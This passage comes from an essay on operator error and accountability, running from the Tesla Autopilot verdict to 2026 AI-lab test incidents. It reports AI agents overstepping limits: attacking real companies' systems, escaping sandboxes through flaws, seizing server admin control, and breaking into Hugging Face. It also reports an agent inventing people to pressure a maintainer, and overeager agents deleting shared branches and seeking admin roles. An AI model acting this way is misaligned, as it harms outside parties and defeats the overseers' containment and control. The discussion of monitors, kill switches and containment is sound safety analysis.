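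The idea fits McGee less well. He chose to speed, he knew that watching for stop signs was his job, and he had repeatedly reset a safeguard meant to stop him. Blaming him did not protect Tesla from the verdict either. The Therac-25's operators are a much better example of people with little control, since their screens showed the wrong dose. An assessor should therefore consider how much the operator knew and could have done at the time, and not assume that every blamed operator is a scapegoat.

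There are good reasons to hold operators responsible. Victims and their families have a legitimate complaint against someone who ignored repeated warnings, and a better-designed car would not change that. Responsibility may also deter bad behavior. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a manufacturers' trade association has told the appeal court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. This concern is partly reasonable, because no company can prevent every reckless act, and drivers who expect the manufacturer to pay might take less care.

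Deterrence applies to carmakers too. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports the reply from an association of plaintiffs' lawyers that liability encourages companies to make safer products. Tesla can change the behaviour of two million cars with one update, whereas punishing McGee, the driver, mainly affects him. There is a case for holding both carmakers and drivers liable, because carmakers would then have more reason to improve their safeguards and drivers more reason to use them.

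The effect of blame also depends on the type of error. The threat of punishment can influence a decision, such as switching Autopilot back on after a strikeout or giving a coding agent more access than it needs. It has much less effect on lapses, because people don't decide to have them. As Bainbridge pointed out, motivation can't keep people watching an uneventful system closely for long, and fear of punishment is a form of motivation. In a safety case, the operator's accountability is therefore weak evidence that they will notice a rare fault, and somewhat better evidence that they will follow a clear rule if they have the time and authority to do so.

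An assessor can't use a court's percentages of fault to measure how much risk a design creates. The percentages settle who pays whom, and a larger share for the operator doesn't have to mean a safer system. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that if the driver had sued instead, the same division of fault would have left the driver with nothing in most states. Tesla would then have owed nothing for the same design flaws because a different person was hurt.

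A contract can't settle that either. If the supplier of the bleed-detection tool requires the hospital to agree that radiologists are fully responsible for every report, the clause may decide who compensates a patient, but on the earlier figures, the hospital would still miss 20 bleeds a year.

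## Mistakes by staff at AI laboratories

Amazon blamed user error for an accident involving its own engineer and its own AI agent. An AI laboratory is in a similar position when a test of a new model goes wrong, because it usually employs both the operators and the developers. The operators are the researchers who train the model, the engineers who run the computers it works on, and the evaluators who measure what it can do, though some evaluators work for outside organisations.

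In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported incidents in which models went beyond the limits of a test. In some cases, someone had set up the test wrongly. In others, the model exploited a flaw that nobody knew about, or staff had deliberately given the model internet access.

### A connection nobody knew was open

Several of the incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Evaluators often switch off the filters that normally block hacking so they can measure everything the model can do. Safety then depends heavily on the test environment, which a person has to configure.

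Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a setup error. Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helps it run such tests, misunderstood each other, and the test machines had internet access that neither company knew about. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were offline, so the models mostly treated the real companies' systems they found as part of the exercise. They broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents date from April, but nobody noticed them until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July.

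Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the incidents. This ratio isn't a failure rate, because Anthropic does not say how many runs used the misconfigured machines. It shows that a laboratory can complete many runs without incident before a setup error causes harm.

The models could have caught the staff's mistake by recognising that they were on the real internet, but their instructions repeated the staff's false assumption, which made this less likely. The models reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued its attack. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Still, an assessor can't judge how serious a setup error is without considering which model will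 encounter it.

OpenAI's models also reached the internet from Irregular's test environment. OpenAI (2026) reports that the fictional target in one test shared its name with a real website, which a model then attacked. Two laboratories relied on Irregular, so weaknesses in its setup affected both.

General training in AI risks would probably not have helped staff who believed the machines were offline. Trying to reach a public website from each machine before the test would have been a better safeguard. Anthropic similarly lists checking every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

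### A software flaw and advice not to stop

In July, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their program packages, not a misconfiguration. But the report describes human decisions that look doubtful in hindsight.

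In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The task required files from the internet, which the agent couldn't reach, so the agent tried to get around the block. Many agents also shared one set of credentials for the package server and used them to leave each other messages. An internal team saw some of this activity, including forbidden internet access, in late May.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the server had failed under heavy use, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began to reach the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI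 did not detect suspicious activity from this second escape until 19 July, by which time the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The advice of 27 June was an oversight failure. The alert worked and people looked into it, but, like the drivers in the Volvo experiment, they did not recognise that they had to act. Stopping the run might not have prevented the later break-in, which used another flaw, but it might have led OpenAI to investigate the agents' messages sooner. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant those messages were. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

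Training can help more here than it could at Irregular. On-call staff could practise with staged alerts, some harmless and some serious, and get feedback on which runs they should have stopped.

### Internet access on purpose

AISI's incident began with its deliberate decision to give models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

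Staff made some setup errors. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompts explain only part of the incident.

The decision to allow internet access was closer to what Reason calls a mistake than to a slip, because staff did what they intended but relied on an outdated assumption. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A checklist limited to whether the settings matched the plan would not have revealed the problem. An assessor also needs to ask when somebody last reviewed the plan, and for which model.

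### Errors in September and December

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training sent messages to a public chatbot, although it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its controls on domain-name lookups, the requests that turn website names into addresses, had a gap. OpenAI later called this a "misconfiguration", according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). That suggests a setup error, although the agent also looked for a way around the restriction.

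OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring produced an alert, which a reviewer acknowledged. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed training on 1 October.

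A setup error can also damage a safety assessment without putting anyone at risk. In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of its hardest simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's finding that a misconfigured router had let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had disabled internet access, so the error endangered nobody, but it changed what the test measured.

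Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The models started with a foothold inside the network, so these 23 successes don't show how often they would get in from outside. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the newer models are clearly more capable if all three started with the same foothold. AISI plans to test models from both inside and outside the network. July's faulty prompts could have biased results in the opposite direction, by making a task seem harder than AISI intended.

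### Vague instructions and overeager agents

Laboratory staff also use AI agents for everyday work. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, but the agent deleted branches on the shared server. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

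Anthropic attributes these cases to overeager models that took more initiative than the user wanted. It distinguishes this from an agent's honest mistakes, such as believing that a shared resource is only for testing. The instructions were vague, and training people to write clearer ones might have helped. But people often give colleagues vague instructions, and a careful colleague would ask before deleting shared work.

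A clear instruction isn't always enough either. When somebody at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing records, the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control, according to Anthropic's account of actions that its automatic classifier blocked. A limit on which roles the agent could assign would have prevented this, though better wording would not have, just as a permission limit would have protected the shared branches.

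The organisations' accounts therefore support different answers about human error in each case:

| Incident | Error in setup or instructions | Doubtful decision or slow response | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Machines left online | Nobody noticed for about three months | One model continued after recognising a real target |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unintended impossible tasks | Shared credentials; advice not to stop | Unknown software flaws |
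| AISI, July | Faulty prompts in some runs | Outdated judgement about internet access | Agents misbehaved even with correct prompts |
| OpenAI, September | Gap in network controls | Confusion about stopping the run | The agent looked for a way around the restriction |
| AISI, December | Router allowed extra access | – | – |
| Anthropic's log | Vague instructions in some cases | – | Overeager models |

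### Safeguards against staff mistakes

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. This protects against some operator errors, because a researcher can't give a training run a connection that the whole cluster lacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection and warns against relying on isolation alone. Complete isolation isn't yet feasible, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, because some monitoring and testing still require outside connections.

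OpenAI continually tests its safeguards by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a connection, and that OpenAI then installed fixes and tightened its network restrictions. Continual tests can catch an engineer's wrong setting before a model in training exploits it, though a future model may find a weakness that today's testers can't. AISI similarly used models to search a trial version of its own research platform for two weeks, and found a previously unnoticed misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

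OpenAI's central system, Control Room, can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that each job has an identifier linked to an approved safety case. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing output, and refuses if somebody has stopped the job. This works even if the researcher's program keeps running. Output also stops if Control Room fails. The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* attributes the delay to stored authorisations, which OpenAI uses to cope with the volume of requests.

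Control Room would help with a run that doesn't stop when it should, but less with confusion about whether to stop it. The delay in September was about 9,000 seconds. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, the 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitoring system has decided to intervene. A faster switch would have made no difference on 27 June, because the advice was to let the run continue. OpenAI also needs clear rules on when to stop a run, and staff who have practised applying them.

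OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before wider release. Reviewers can find a mistake before it reaches more users, but the incidents in training and evaluation happened before the review stage. OpenAI also says its higher security standards for research have brought "great cost and delays".

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designs them, which allowed it to resume most of its evaluations.

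### Frameworks that start from the model

Laboratories publish policies for managing severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the independent evaluation organisation METR, lists features that these policies share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, and internal and external oversight. Such commitments can reduce the harm from staff mistakes, but they don't show that the person who configures a test is competent.

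OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for "High" and "Critical" capability. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Staff find out what a model can do by testing it, so a setup error can let it out of the test environment before they know which safeguards it needs. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that the framework was out of date and that the company was rewriting it.

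The laboratories' incident reports do not propose training for the people who set up or supervise tests. Anthropic promises better monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers. In its account of the outside tests, OpenAI promises to review how it agrees their scope, isolation and stopping conditions. AISI's first report lists tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better test design. The organisations may provide such training without mentioning it, and putting technical measures first is consistent with the order of precedence. But the decisions of June and September show that people still have to interpret alerts, so an assessor should ask how well they do it.

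### Containment and outside checks

The laboratories' main argument for technical containment is that nobody can be sure how a new model will behave. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The same argument applies to staff. AISI found that in several of the July cases the attack failed only because people were vigilant, and a more capable agent might have deceived the maintainer.

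However, people also build and configure the containment. The errors at Irregular, at OpenAI in September and at AISI in December were all in the test environment. An assessor therefore needs evidence that the containment works, such as the results of repeated escape attempts, before relying on it more than on a trained evaluator.

Outside checks are valuable partly because a laboratory, like Amazon, has an interest in how people classify its accidents. It may prefer to report a badly configured test rather than an unsafe model. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). AISI investigated its own incident, which mostly involved an Anthropic model, and found that alignment failures had contributed. The incidents differed, so both may be right, but an independent reviewer with access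 to the records is better placed to judge.

Some of this review is under way. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings on the Hugging Face incident, and worked with METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. Anthropic and AISI both said they planned independent reviews by METR. Less outside evidence exists on the new safeguards. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results for Control Room, or how often it has stopped jobs because of false alerts. Without such evidence, an assessor faces the same difficulty as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, who could not tell how quickly people would intervene.

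Outside organisations make mistakes too. Irregular and AISI were both testing other companies' models when their incidents occurred. Giving more evaluators access to a powerful model with its filters off creates more environments that somebody could misconfigure. An outside body that runs its own tests therefore needs containment as strong as the laboratory's. Reviewing the records of a finished test does not add this risk.
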